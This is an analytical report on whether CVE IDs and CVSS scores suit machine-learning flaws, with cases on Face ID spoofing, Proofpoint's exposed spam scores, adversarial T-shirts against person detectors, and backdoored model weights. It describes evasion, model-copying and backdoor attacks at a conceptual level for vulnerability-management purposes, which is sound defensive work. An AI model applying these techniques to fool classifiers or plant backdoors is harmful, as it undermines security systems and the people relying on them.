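The precedent in the paper is CVE-2004-2761, the ID for the weakness in MD5. Researchers described a theoretical weakness in 1996 and produced two files with the same fingerprint in 2004. By the end of 2008 they could forge a certificate that let them impersonate a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for the identity of websites. According to MITRE's *CVE-2004-2761*, MITRE reserved and published the ID on 5 January 2009, more than four years after the flaw's listed public date. The record has "n/a" for the supplier, product and version. A flaw in an algorithm can therefore get an ID years after it becomes public, even if the record names no product.

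Spring and colleagues don't mention a second precedent, SHA-1, which is another method of computing fingerprints. MITRE published CVE-2005-4900 for it in October 2016, again without a supplier or version. The record, as shown in NVD's *CVE-2005-4900* (2016), includes an unusual remark that the ID exists to provide a common name and that its existence "is not, by itself, a technology recommendation". A record for gradient descent could include the same remark so that readers don't take it as advice to stop using neural networks. The SHA-1 case also casts doubt on the paper's suggestion that MD5 was probably the last algorithm-level flaw practitioners had to deal with, since researchers announced the first SHA-1 collision in 2017.

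Software maintainers responded differently to the MD5 ID. Microsoft said the flaw was not a vulnerability in a Microsoft product and needed no security update. Debian's *CVE-2004-2761* calls it a general weakness that doesn't need tracking for each package, and SUSE lists its products as unaffected. But Ubuntu's *CVE-2004-2761* (2009) lists fixed versions of Firefox and of NSS, a cryptographic library, under the shared ID. Suppliers would probably respond similarly to a single ID for gradient descent, with some changing their products and many deciding that it didn't apply to them.

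MD5 differs from gradient descent in two ways, the first being that it has something like an owner. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards, published the MD5 specification, and *CVE-2004-2761* (2009), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the affected product under the IETF's name. The IETF eventually published Turner and Chen's *MD5 and HMAC-MD5 Security Considerations* (2011), which replaced the security advice in the original specification and warned against using MD5 wherever collision resistance is required.

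The other difference is that MD5 users had an alternative, whereas CERT/CC had no comparable replacement to recommend for gradient descent. CERT/CC wrote in both notes that no practical solution was known, but in the MD5 note it also told everyone to stop using MD5. NVD's *CVE-2004-2761* notes that certificate authorities were quickly moving to SHA-1, and that RapidSSL certificates had switched by 31 December 2008, one day after the forged certificate became public.

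### Why several analysts preferred a CWE entry

Spring and colleagues discussed the case with CERT/CC analysts. Several people in that discussion, authors included, thought that VU#425163 and similar issues might be better suited to a category, such as a CWE entry, than to CVE IDs. They gave four reasons.

A company can patent a particular model for a particular purpose, but not a general method such as logistic regression, and the authors couldn't settle who, if anyone, owns gradient descent in the sense that matters for CVE. The MD5 and SHA-1 records show that an ID can be assigned without a supplier, but the ID is less useful because there is nobody to notify, to confirm the flaw or to publish a corrected version.

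Attackers can't reach the inputs of every model, so a product's use of gradient descent doesn't show that it is exploitable. Exposure also varies for other software. A vulnerable web server is hard to attack when disconnected from the internet, but its vulnerability still has an ID. The objection is stronger as an argument about how to count vulnerabilities, since it suggests that the exposed products are the vulnerable ones and should have their own IDs.

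**Defence in depth is the only remedy.** Under version 3.0 of the rules, the lack of a fix was not a listed reason for refusing an ID, and rule 7.4.8 discouraged authorities from considering unlisted reasons. The argument is stronger when it is about whether an ID would be useful. Someone who learns that a product contains a neural network can only add protection around it or accept the risk, whereas MD5 can be replaced.

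**Many organisations must promptly fix anything with a CVE ID.** A security team with such a policy would have a permanently overdue item for a flaw it couldn't fix. This is the most practical of the objections, but it concerns the policies of CVE's users, not whether a vulnerability exists. An organisation can write exceptions into its policy, and US federal agencies have been able to put off lower-risk vulnerabilities since CISA's new directive in June 2026.

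These reasons show that an ID would be of limited help to a system administrator, but not that the rules forbid one. A flaw can also have both a CVE ID and a CWE category, although these reasons treat the two as alternatives. MD5 has both. CIRCL's *CVE-2004-2761* (2009) shows that CISA added the category CWE-328, "Use of Weak Hash", to the MD5 record in May 2026. The gradient descent flaw already had a possible category in 2020, CWE-1039, which concerns altered inputs to recognition systems.

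The paper makes no final recommendation. According to the paper, the rules favour a CVE ID while some professional analysts see a weakness, and it is unclear whether the rules or the analysts' intuitions should change. It would be wrong to cite the paper as CERT/CC's decision against CVE IDs for machine learning.

### Why the severity score comes out at 10.0

CERT/CC left the note's CVSS fields blank, so the zeros displayed there do not mean that CERT/CC judged the flaw harmless. Spring and colleagues worked out a CVSS 3.1 score for the flaw. Analysts are supposed to score the reasonable worst case, and the paper's choices are below, with numerical weights from the CVSS standard.

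| Metric | Choice | Weight | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 | An attacker can submit inputs remotely in some systems |
| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 | An attacker can automate the attack |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 | Some systems accept inputs without a login |
| User interaction | None | 0.85 | The victim doesn't have to do anything |
| Scope | Changed | changes the formula | The model can affect the car or robot that contains it |
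| Confidentiality | None | 0 | The analyst ignores any leak of information |
| Integrity | High | 0.56 | The attacker controls the classification |
| Availability | High | 0.56 | A car could crash |

The first four weights give the exploitability:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89

The three impact weights combine into a subscore, which CVSS calls ISS:

ISS = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56) = 0.8064

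Because the scope is changed, the impact is:

7.52 × (0.8064 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.8064 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 5.76

For a changed scope, CVSS adds impact and exploitability and multiplies the sum by 1.08. The result is about 10.42, which CVSS caps at 10.0.

The flaw gets the highest possible CVSS score even though the analyst assumed no loss of confidentiality. Spring and colleagues thought the score was probably unreasonable, or at least inconsistent with the scores of other vulnerabilities. They suspected the problem was with CVSS, which has also drawn complaints from people who work with medical devices, robots and industrial control systems.

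Part of the problem is that the worst case combines different systems. It takes the remote attacker from an online service and the crash from a car that researchers fooled with stickers on the road. CVSS has no attack vector that fits such stickers well. If an analyst scored only the car and counted the stickers as a physical attack (weight 0.20), the exploitability would fall to about 0.91 and the score to 7.3.

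The score varies even more between applications. If an attacker can make an online photo album put a picture in the wrong folder, the flaw scores 5.3, assuming low integrity impact, no other impact and an unchanged scope. The cheque reader would score 7.5 with high integrity impact and otherwise the same choices. All of these products would share a single ID with a score of 10.0, and their owners could learn very little about their own risk from that score.

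The scores for the cryptographic precedents are also inconsistent. The MD5 flaw scored 5.0 under CVSS 2.0, and CISA gave it 9.8 under version 3.1 in 2026. In the same month CISA gave the SHA-1 flaw 5.9, as CIRCL's *CVE-2005-4900* (2016) shows, although the two records describe the same kind of weakness in almost the same words. CISA treated an attack on SHA-1 as harder and its impact as limited to confidentiality. Some difference may be justified, but scores this far apart are a poor basis for ranking flaws in algorithms.

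Spring and colleagues preferred a scheme in which different groups, such as suppliers and users, set priorities according to their own circumstances. CISA now records some inputs to such a scheme alongside CVSS scores. For MD5, the values are "none" for known exploitation, "yes" for whether an attacker can automate the attack and "total" for technical impact. An owner who also knows what the system does could decide better from these values than from the CVSS score of 9.8 alone.

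### What an ID would change in practice

Spring and colleagues expected IDs for learning algorithms to add only a small percentage to the roughly 20,000 assigned each year at the time. Different algorithms would get different IDs even if they had the same type of flaw, just as two browsers with buffer overflows do. Versions of one algorithm would share an ID unless someone could fix them independently.

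Vulnerability discovery would change mainly in who counts as a discoverer. Researchers had published more than 1,900 papers on attacking and defending machine learning since 2014, mostly without thinking of themselves as vulnerability researchers. Report handlers would have to learn enough about machine learning to assess this research. The paper suggests a specialised response team for open-source machine learning, like those for industrial control systems.

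Coordination would be harder. The people who discovered the flaw would probably be confused and ask why something known for years needed an ID now. There is also no list of products that use a given training algorithm, so a coordinator wouldn't know which suppliers to contact. Some suppliers might refuse to say which algorithm they use, on the grounds that the choice is intellectual property. Spring and colleagues claim only that an ID might start conversations between two groups that rarely talk, not that it would solve any of these problems.

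Security researchers normally tell the vendor about a flaw and allow time for a fix before publishing, while machine learning researchers tend to publish attacks without warning anyone. Spring and colleagues were almost certain that these norms would conflict, but did not predict how the conflict would end.

The ID might prompt no response. Suppliers seldom disclose how they trained their models, so scanners would have nothing to match the ID against, and it has no operational effect if security teams can't find the flaw in their systems. Teams that record the flaw by hand may learn exactly which systems are vulnerable but still have no fix to apply. The paper's more hopeful prediction is that owners would realise how many vulnerable systems they have and reconsider whether they need them or should protect them better. That would be a benefit, although a well-publicised warning without an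 ID could achieve much of it.

### The result under the current rules

The current version of the rules, 4.2.0, would apply if someone requested an ID for VU#425163 today. The table shows the rules most relevant to this case.

| Issue | Version 3.0 (2020) | Version 4.2.0 (2026) | Effect on the case for an ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security impact | Authorities MAY accept an issue with a negative impact (7.1.3) | Issues without a security impact SHOULD NOT count (4.1.2) | Slightly weaker |
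| Flaws in algorithms | No specific rule | MAY count after changes over time, with MD5 as an example (4.1.13) | Stronger |
| No fix available | Not a listed reason to refuse (7.4.8) | Authorities SHOULD assign anyway (4.2.7) | Stronger |
| No clear decision possible | Left to the authority's discretion | Authorities SHOULD assign (4.4.3) | Stronger |
| Number of IDs | Three branches (7.2.5) | The same three branches (4.2.14) | None |
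| Details of the product | Name and versions required (8.1) | At least one affected product, with details such as names, versions or dates (5.1.3) | Slightly stronger |

The CVE Program's rules still favour assigning an ID. Two of the analysts' objections, that the flaw has no owner and that it has no fix, have even less support than before. An authority whose staff are as divided as CERT/CC's were in 2020 should now assign an ID.

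The rule on imperfect detection (4.1.6) is the main obstacle that did not exist in 2020. It could exclude malware scanners and similar security tools, which CERT/CC singled out as especially exposed because attackers supply their inputs by design. It would not exclude the whole flaw, since many classifiers are not used to detect attacks. A record for the algorithm might therefore need a statement that not every bypass of a security tool counts as a vulnerability.

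The number of IDs is still the weakest part of the argument because it depends on whether shielding a model from attackers counts as secure use. An authority that was unsure would assign separate IDs, and would then have to identify particular products and show that attackers can exploit them. CERT/CC did not attempt this in its generic note.

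## Flaws in particular trained models: Face ID, Proofpoint and public object detectors

A flaw in a named product is easier to handle than one in gradient descent, because the product's supplier can confirm the flaw and change the product. CVE IDs already exist for two products that rely on trained models: Face ID, which unlocks an Apple phone by recognising its owner's face, and Proofpoint's email filter. Apple changed its models, but Proofpoint did not, so its case is mostly about something other than the model.

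### Face ID

Wish Wu of Ant-Financial's Light-Year Security Lab reported that a 3D likeness of a phone's owner might unlock the phone. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) lists this as CVE-2019-8760 and describes the fix as "improving Face ID machine learning models".

Apple gave no further details, so it is unclear whether it retrained the models, replaced them or added new ones. It may only have changed how close a match the phone requires, though "improving" a model would be an odd description of that change. Many other entries in the same advisory describe code fixes, such as better input validation, but the Face ID entry does not. It seems reasonable to count this as a model flaw that received an ID. Spring and colleagues were more cautious in 2020, saying only that this was possible.

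CIRCL's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019) shows that Apple assigned the ID itself and listed the affected product as iOS before version 13, which avoided the need to name a model. The improved models came with the operating system, so they didn't need their own version number, and a security team could respond by updating its phones without knowing that machine learning was involved. The listing is slightly too broad, because the flaw affects only the iPhone X and later, but iOS 13 also runs on the iPhone 6s. A scanner that relies on the record alone would report the flaw on older phones that can't have it.

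Two later CVE Program records, *CVE-2021-30863* (2021) and *CVE-2023-41069* (2024), describe the flaw in almost the same words, and both times Apple responded by improving its "anti-spoofing models". Apple credited Wu again in 2021, according to iMore's *Apple says it has improved Face ID security*.

Apple put no CWE number in any of these records, so the labels come from other organizations. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019) gives a general category for authentication problems, while INCIBE's *CVE-2021-30863* (2021) gives no specific category. CISA added a CWE label and a score to the latest record.

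| ID | First fixed version | CWE label | CVSS 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2019-8760 | iOS 13 | CWE-287, authentication issues | 6.8 |
| CVE-2021-30863 | iOS 15 | None specific | 6.8 |
| CVE-2023-41069 | iOS 17 | CWE-290, authentication bypass by spoofing | 5.5 |

CVSS gives a score of 6.8 if, for example, the attacker has physical access to the phone, needs no action from a user and can seriously harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. CISA scored the flaw 5.5, assuming that a user has to do something and that the attack does not affect confidentiality. The second assumption is hard to defend, because a stranger who unlocks a phone can read the messages on it.

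Apple may have partly fixed the same weakness each time, or the later likenesses may have exploited different weaknesses in the models. The 2021 record lists every version before iOS 15 as affected, including iOS 13, where Apple had fixed the original flaw, and the latest record lists every version before iOS 17. This is only weak evidence that the same likeness would have worked on all these versions, because a supplier can list earlier versions without testing them. But anyone who read only the 2019 record would have concluded that iOS 13 was safe from 3D likenesses, and Apple's later records contradict that.

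The Face ID flaw would almost certainly get an ID under the current rules. Apple acknowledged it, and other authorities should accept a supplier's acknowledgement. Under CVE Program rule 4.1.4, authorities should not treat physical attacks as vulnerabilities unless the product has a security feature, supported claim or policy that defends against them. Holding a model of a head in front of a phone is a physical attack, but Face ID meets the exception because it is a security feature meant to keep strangers out.

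The rule on imperfect detection (4.1.6) could have been a more serious obstacle. Anti-spoofing models detect fakes, and they will probably always miss some. Apple could have cited this rule to reject Wu's report, and Wu would then have had to argue that authentication is different from detection or that the models had a specific fault. So the CVE ID depended a good deal on Apple's willingness to call the flaw a vulnerability.

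### Proofpoint's exposed scores

Proofpoint Email Protection scores email for spam and can write the scores into each message's headers. Researchers showed that an outsider could collect these scores and train a model to reproduce them. An attacker could then study the copy to learn what kinds of email the real filter scored favourably.

MITRE, not Proofpoint, assigned the ID and published the record on 30 March 2020, according to the CVE Program's *CVE-2019-20634*. The fields for supplier, product, version and type of flaw all contain "n/a", although the description names the product and gives the affected range as "through 2019-09-08". That end date probably comes from the researchers' presentation at the DerbyCon conference, not from a change by Proofpoint.

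Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) states that the flaw affects all versions of the product, but doesn't offer a retrained model or a software patch. The scores could reach an outsider when a customer's mail server bounced a message for a non-existent address and left the headers in place. Proofpoint therefore recommended that customers check recipients' addresses before passing messages on, and said they could also stop adding the header. Proofpoint's CVSS rating classes the remedy as a temporary fix.

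Proofpoint also disputed how useful the copy would be. It pointed out that:

- the copied score is an intermediate value that the product doesn't use directly to block spam
- the company updates its spam rules every five minutes
- the vast majority of customers also use a second engine, which updates its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient

The argument about the second engine is the most persuasive, because if a model differs between recipients and keeps changing, a copy of it would soon be out of date. Frequent rule updates are less reassuring, because the rules can change every five minutes while the model's general tendencies stay much the same.

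Ordinary retraining would not have fixed this flaw. If the scores remained visible, someone could collect a new set and copy the retrained model too.

NVD's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020) combines two problems that Proofpoint could fix independently. Outsiders could see the filter's scores, and a carefully worded email can get past the filter. Hiding the scores would stop the leak, but spammers could still find wordings that work by trial and error. The severity score of 3.7 seems to cover only the leak, since it is based on a low impact on confidentiality and none on integrity. The record's label, CWE-697 "Incorrect Comparison", doesn't describe either problem well.

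Today, rule 4.1.6 would probably exclude bypassing the filter, since one bypass doesn't make the technique fundamentally ineffective. There is a stronger case for assigning an ID to the exposed scores, because they give an attacker inside information about a security product. An authority could treat them as a specific vulnerability in Proofpoint's implementation, and the rule makes an exception for such vulnerabilities.

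There are reasonable objections to assigning an ID. The header is deliberate, because customers use it to see scoring results in other systems, and the leak also needs a mail server that bounces messages. Authorities may excuse a default setting that is well documented and widely known, but it seems unlikely that many customers realised the header could help someone copy the filter. An authority that was unsure should still assign an ID. The most sensible ID would cover only the exposed scores, which are a leak in an application rather than a model flaw.

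### A T-shirt that hides its wearer

Face ID and Proofpoint's filter each belong to one company. Many other trained models are public files that anyone can download, alter and pass on. The counting rules are much harder to apply to those models. Spring and colleagues explored the problem with an imaginary ID called CVE-tee.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed a pattern on a T-shirt to make object detectors miss the person wearing it. An object detector draws boxes around things in an image and scores each box for how likely it is to contain a person, a car and so on. The pattern is meant to lower the "person" scores around the wearer so far that the detector finds nobody there.

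Cloth wrinkles when people move, which distorts a printed pattern. Xu and colleagues filmed a person in a checkerboard shirt to measure how the fabric bent. They optimised the pattern to work, on average, across many simulated wrinkles, lighting conditions and positions.

The pattern succeeded against the YOLOv2 detector 74% of the time when the researchers added it to video digitally and 57% of the time when someone wore the printed shirt. An earlier pattern, which other researchers had designed for flat cardboard, succeeded only 18% of the time on a shirt. With new people and places, the newer pattern succeeded 59% of the time against YOLOv2 and 48% of the time against a second detector, Faster R-CNN.

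A shirt with a 57% success rate would still leave its wearer detectable some of the time. If that rate applied to each video frame and frames were independent, the chance of staying hidden for ten frames in a row would be 0.57¹⁰, or about 0.4%. The real chance would be higher because neighbouring frames look alike. But a burglar alarm triggered by a single detection would be harder to fool than one that requires detections in several consecutive frames.

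CVE-tee would cover two downloadable files, a version of Faster R-CNN from torchvision (a library of vision models) and a YOLOv2 file from the detector's original developer. Both were trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs of everyday scenes.

Xu and colleagues did not specify which files they attacked. Spring and colleagues thought the paper contained enough detail to conclude that these two were vulnerable, which is a weaker basis than testing them. Xu and colleagues warn that attacks transfer between detectors much less well in the physical world than digitally, so another file with the same design and training data might resist the shirt. An authority today needs "reasonable evidence" of a vulnerability, and could get it by testing the pattern on the exact files.

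CVE-tee would also face other obstacles. Neither file has a security policy, since people also use object detectors to count shoppers or sort holiday photos. A patterned shirt might count as a physical attack, and a general-purpose detector comes with no claim that it resists one. If a company builds a burglar alarm around one of these files, the alarm has an obvious policy, but the company can argue that detecting intruders is inherently imperfect. The discussion of the counting problem below assumes that an authority has overcome these obstacles.

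### Thirteen files and one pattern

Suppose a pattern fools both the YOLOv2 file and the Faster R-CNN file. Ten companies have each fine-tuned the YOLOv2 file by training it further on their own images, and the pattern fools all ten copies. YOLOv2's developer then trains a successor from scratch, with patterned shirts in the training data, and publishes it. The old pattern seldom fools the successor, but researchers soon find a new pattern that fools it.

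The original YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN files are the easiest case. Retraining YOLOv2 does not fix the flaw in Faster R-CNN, so the two flaws are independently fixable and should have separate CVE IDs.

It may seem strange to give two IDs to something that a single shirt can exploit. But Xu and colleagues had to design for both detectors to get a shirt that worked on both. Let φ₁(δ) and φ₂(δ) measure how well the two detectors still find a person wearing pattern δ. The researchers looked for the pattern that solves

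min over δ, max over w: w₁φ₁(δ) + w₂φ₂(δ) − (γ/2)‖w − ½‖² + λg(δ)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are non-negative and sum to 1, and the last term favours smooth patterns. If γ is zero, all the weight goes to whichever detector is currently harder to fool. If γ is very large, both detectors count equally.

For example, suppose one pattern leaves scores of 0.1 and 0.7, while another leaves 0.45 and 0.45. The first has the lower average, 0.40 against 0.45, but one detector would still detect the wearer with a score of 0.7. With γ at zero, the method picks the second pattern because its worst score is lower. Because the pattern is adjusted to work against both detectors, its success doesn't show that they have the same defect.

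Both detectors were trained on COCO, so someone could still argue for a single ID by treating the data set as the vulnerable product. Spring and colleagues leave open whether an ID would be more useful for a data set or a training framework than for a model. To justify an ID for COCO, an authority would need some evidence that detectors trained on other photographs resist the shirt.

The ten copies are a harder case because the answer depends on whether they share vulnerable code with the original. Many weights in a neural network contribute to each detection, and fine-tuning may shift any of them slightly. Nobody can identify the weights that make the detector vulnerable to the shirt and check whether a copy still has them.

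There are at least three ways to decide whether two sets of weights count as shared code, and they lead to very different totals.

| Weights count as shared if | IDs for the two originals and ten copies | IDs including the successor |
|---|---|---|
| The files are identical | 12 | 12 or 13 |
| One model descends from the other | 2 | 2 or 3 |
| The same pattern fools both models | 1 | 1 or 2 |

Requiring identical files for a shared ID is simple, but a company could change one weight trivially and get a separate ID for the same flaw. Grouping models by descent is closer to how people treat copied and modified code. However, it can include models that no longer have the flaw, because a company may have removed it by fine-tuning its copy on patterned shirts.

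Defining a flaw by a model's behaviour would put models that share no weights under one CVE ID. It would also require a minimum success rate for the attack. If a pattern fools one copy 57% of the time and another 18%, the authority assigning the ID would have to decide whether both have the flaw.

The best approach is probably to group models by descent and then test the copies against the pattern. YOLOv2 and the copies that the pattern fools would share an ID, Faster R-CNN would have its own, and the record would list any copy that resists the pattern as unaffected. Authorities can also list a product's status as "unknown", permanently if necessary, when they suspect that it is affected but nobody has investigated. That status would suit the many fine-tuned copies that no one will test.

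The rules allow this approach but don't require it. An authority that can't tell whether the copies share vulnerable code should assign separate IDs, so the cautious total is 12. Spring and colleagues expected flaws in trained models to add no more than several hundred IDs a year. At 12 IDs per pattern, 25 patterns would need 300 IDs.

The copies can share one ID even though each company has to fix its own. A flaw in a software library also has one ID, although every product that includes the library needs an update.

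When a fix is incomplete, the rules let the authority either extend the existing ID to the successor or assign a new one. Extending the ID makes sense if the old pattern still works fairly often. If only a new pattern works, a new ID is clearer, because users of the successor would think retraining had already dealt with the old one.

### Whether attacks carry over

These totals depend on facts that an authority would have to check, especially whether a pattern that fools one model also fools related models. The evidence on this is mixed.

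The Proofpoint case suggests that attacks can transfer between models that share no weights, provided that one has learned to imitate the other, because lessons from the copied model applied to the real filter. Xu and colleagues found that attacks transferred less well between two independently trained detectors once they had printed the pattern, so they optimised it against both at once.

An attack on a model should work less reliably on a fine-tuned copy than on an exact duplicate, but more reliably than on an independently trained model, because the copy starts with the original's weights. How much more reliably would depend on how long the company trained the copy and on what data. Teaching it to recognise a few new products may barely change how it detects people, while retraining it on infrared images may change almost everything. Being derived from a vulnerable model is therefore a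 good reason to test a copy, but not enough to declare it vulnerable.

Even against a single model, an attack's success varies with the conditions. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* that earlier patterns could lose most of their effect when the camera angle changed. They designed a texture to cover whole garments, and T-shirts, skirts and dresses made with it fooled detectors from several directions.

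If the dress fools the same YOLOv2 file as the T-shirt did, it is a better attack but not necessarily a new vulnerability. The dress should get its own ID only if the developer could fix one problem without fixing the other. Naming an ID after a garment would therefore be misleading, and the record should describe the detector's failure.

These experiments used detectors from around 2015 and 2016, so the exact rates may not hold for newer models. But with those, too, an authority couldn't infer one model's result from another's.

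### What retraining fixes

Retraining a model may stop the reported attack completely or only make it succeed less often. Face ID is the best real example. Apple changed its models for iOS 13, iOS 15 and iOS 17, each time because a 3D likeness might unlock a phone. The changes presumably made the attack harder, but Apple published no success rates, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

Lowering the success rate of each attempt can protect a phone less than expected, because an attacker gets several attempts. Suppose a phone allows five attempts before it demands a passcode, and a likeness succeeds in half of all attempts. An attacker who gets all five attempts has a 97% chance of unlocking the phone. If retraining cuts the success rate to one in ten, the chance is still 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). This assumes that the attempts are independent, but in practice a likeness that fails once may be more likely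 to fail again, which would lower the figure.

The T-shirt, by contrast, has to keep working in frame after frame, so a modest improvement in the detector could make it useless. The same reduction in success rate might therefore be a fix for a camera system but not for a phone.

Retraining can also introduce errors. A detector retrained to find people behind busy patterns might start to label curtains as people. Users of the old model would need to test the new one on ordinary images as well as on the attack, and might reasonably decide to keep the old model and protect it in other ways.

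For CVE-tee, Spring and colleagues suggest that a site could require uniforms and have people enforce the rule, or switch to infrared cameras with a detector trained on infrared images, since a pattern of heat is harder to produce than a printed shirt. This advice is much more specific than any that could accompany an ID for gradient descent, which is one of the better arguments for assigning IDs to particular models. The advice still depends on the site, since a shopping street can't require uniforms the way a warehouse can.

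### What "fixed version" can mean

CVE Records should list fixed versions. In a version with a fixed buffer overflow, the faulty code is normally gone and no input can trigger the same overflow. When a supplier calls a trained model fixed, it may mean only that the reported example no longer works, or that a certain kind of attack succeeds less often than some limit in a particular test. It is hard to see how a supplier could promise that no 3D likeness or printed pattern will ever work. Spring and colleagues noted in 2020 that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences.

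"Fixed in iOS 13" probably referred to the likenesses that Apple had tested. The record would have been more useful if it had included the test result, for example "none of 20 likenesses unlocked the phone in 100 attempts", because users could then have seen that a better likeness might still work. The rules don't require this information, but a supplier can include it in the description or a linked advisory.

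If every model remains vulnerable to some attack, every released model could have an open CVE ID. Spring and colleagues thought this would not necessarily be bad, because it would make clear that using these models for security needs careful thought. That seems optimistic, because a warning that applies to every product soon stops affecting which one people choose. CVSS would also probably rate most of these flaws as critical, which would draw attention away from urgent patches.

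Researchers might also take an ID as a criticism of their work and stop sharing their models. Spring and colleagues raise this risk and point out that a researcher can't respond by correcting a line of code. They are still fairly hopeful, because makers of medical devices once had similar difficulties with vulnerability reports and have gradually built working relationships with security teams.

### How to name a trained model

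A fixed version is useful only if people can tell which version they have. Spring and colleagues describe a trained model as a component with "a defined version", but the versions in their two examples are not equally well defined.

The torchvision file is called fasterrcnn_resnet50_fpn_coco-258fb6c6.pth. The name gives the detector's design and its training data, and the characters after the hyphen are part of a hash, or fingerprint, of the file. The other file is called yolov2.weights, where the "2" is the version of the detector's design, not of the weights. Anyone can train new weights with the same design.

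"Faster R-CNN trained on COCO" is also an imprecise name. The designers released one implementation in MATLAB and later another in Python, and other developers wrote versions for several machine learning libraries. Each can produce different weights. Spring and colleagues suggest that the resulting weight files may be similar enough to share an ID, but acknowledge that it would be difficult to track them all and the models derived from them.

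A full hash identifies a file exactly, so a scanner that can read the torchvision file could recognise it even if a company has renamed it and built it into a camera. But the hash changes completely if the company fine-tunes the model or merely saves it in another format. To find these altered versions of a vulnerable model, scanners would need a separate record of which model each one came from.

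A product's version is often enough to identify the model inside it, as it was for Face ID. This works as long as the supplier changes the model only when it changes the version number. Proofpoint's spam rules, updated every five minutes, would need more than 100,000 version numbers a year. A record can give dates instead, but a date doesn't identify a single model if the model differs between recipients, as in Proofpoint's second engine.

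The record for a public model could therefore list the file's name, source, publication date and full hash, along with the known models derived from it and the status of each. The rules already allow most of this, since a record should include whatever details are needed to identify the vulnerability. Getting the information is harder. A camera maker, for example, may not publish which detector it uses or how it has altered the model, and without that its customers could not connect a warning about yolov2.weights with their own cameras.

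## Backdoored model weights and the dispute over whether a model can be the vulnerable product

*Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a post on NVIDIA's developer blog, argues that a CVE Record should almost never name a file of weights, such as yolov2.weights, as the affected product. NVIDIA would instead assign IDs to the software that loads and uses the weights. Two CISA officials take a different view, arguing that AI is software and that its developers should adopt ordinary security practices, including vulnerability identifiers. A published model with a planted backdoor is a good test of both positions because it is the one case in which NVIDIA accepts that an ID for the weights might be useful.

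### NVIDIA's two questions

NVIDIA describes a model as a static file that does nothing until a framework such as TensorFlow loads it and an application gives it an input. It argues that the real vulnerabilities are in the framework and the application, which contain the code that handles sessions, data and file formats. In its view, proposals to assign CVE IDs to models mostly concern that code, supply chain problems such as tampered weights, or inherent statistical behaviour such as memorising training data.

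NVIDIA asks two questions about any proposed ID for a model:

- Has the model failed at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property? (Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an answer.)
- Is the issue unique to this model, so that an ID would help users find and remedy it?

NVIDIA expects the answer to both questions to be no in almost every case. Users would then learn from a CVE ID only that their model is open to a known family of attacks, which is true of all models.

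NVIDIA's two questions don't come from the CVE Program's rules and make more sense as a proposal about when an ID is useful. Under the rules, a product can be vulnerable even when it does exactly what its designers intended, as MD5 does when it computes a fingerprint correctly. The rules also don't exclude a flaw common to every use of a technique, since they call for a single ID if the technique can't be used securely. NVIDIA summarises the CVE definition as a weakness that violates a "guarantee" of confidentiality, integrity or availability, omitting the part about implicit security policies.

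In one sense, a model works as "intended" whenever the computer does the arithmetic correctly. NVIDIA relies on this sense when it writes that a model fooled by an adversarial input "applies its parameters as trained". But a backdoored cheque reader also applies its parameters as trained when a small star makes it read 9,000. To count the backdoor as a failure, NVIDIA has to define "intended" by the purpose people use the model for, and by that standard the cheque reader also fails when a forger's faint strokes make it read a 1 as a 7. The question about intended function therefore has the same answer for backdoors and evasion, so only the question about uniqueness can separate them.

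### The comparison with SQL injection

NVIDIA's comparison with blind SQL injection depends on the database answering every query correctly. The attacker extracts the database's contents one bit at a time, for example by asking whether the first letter of a password comes before M.

This description fits attacks that do harm through many correct answers. For example, someone can copy a model by submitting thousands of inputs and training a new model on the outputs. Each answer is correct, and the application could have limited the number of answers or their detail.

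In evasion, by contrast, the forger is a customer entitled to submit a cheque, and the model produces a wrong output for a legitimate request. Web developers can remove the vulnerability by sending the query and the user's text to the database separately, so that the text never becomes part of the command. The bank has no equivalent fix. It could add a filter for altered cheques, but the filter would probably be another trained model, which the forger could also try to fool.

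### The verdicts on five kinds of attack

NVIDIA applies its argument to five kinds of attack.

| Attack | Where NVIDIA places the fault | Remedies it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting the weights or copying the model's behaviour | The application allows unlimited queries or gives overly detailed output | Access control and output handling |
| Recovering training data from the model's answers | The system lets attackers exploit normal inference | Differential privacy or query monitoring |
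| Adversarial inputs | The application doesn't detect or limit them | Controls in the application |
| Malicious code that runs when a model is loaded | The file format or the framework | A safe format or a different framework |
| Poisoned training data | The model itself, if the result is a backdoor | Provenance and authenticity checks, or possibly a CVE ID |

The verdict on extraction agrees with the Proofpoint case, where the remedy was to hide the scores, not to retrain the filter.

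The verdict on malicious code is also sound. Code hidden in a model file, such as a Python pickle file, is separate from what the model learned, and converting the weights to a format that holds only numbers removes it.

A backdoor in the weights survives that conversion because it consists of numbers. A scanner that searches model files for hidden code would not flag the backdoored cheque reader.

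NVIDIA is less convincing about training data. An attacker may be able to work out whether a certain person's record was in the training set, or get the model to reproduce it. NVIDIA attributes this to overfitting, in which a model learns individual examples too closely, and says that system-level measures have to deal with it. But one of the two measures it names, differential privacy, usually changes the model rather than the application, by adding noise during training to limit any single record's influence on the weights.

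Developers can address adversarial inputs in the model itself, not only in the application. Apple, for example, responded to 3D likenesses used against Face ID by improving its models.

### The view from CISA

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring argue that AI developers should follow the same practices as other software developers, including vulnerability management. They say AI developers have built up a large technical debt by avoiding these practices. In August 2023, Lai was CISA's AI security lead, and Spring, lead author on the 2020 paper on gradient descent, was a senior technical adviser there.

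Lai and Spring write that AI engineers "must institute vulnerability identifiers like Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) IDs", where "like" allows for another scheme. In the next sentence, they say they want models and their dependencies, "including data", to appear in software bills of materials (SBOMs), which list the components in a product. The article doesn't demand CVE IDs for models and data, though readers could easily merge the two sentences into that demand.

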